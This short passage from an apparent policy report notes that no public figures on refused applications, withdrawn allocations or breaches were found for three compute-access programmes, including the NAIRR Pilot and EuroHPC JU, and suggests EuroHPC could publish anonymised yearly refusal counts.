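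Searches found no figures for refused applications, withdrawn allocations or breaches in any of the three programmes, though such figures may exist. A presentation for applicants by the NAIRR Pilot (2025) covers common reasons for rejection, so NAIRR expects some proposals to fail. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists its governing board's decisions to approve large research projects, and EuroHPC could publish a yearly count of refusals and withdrawals there without naming the companies.
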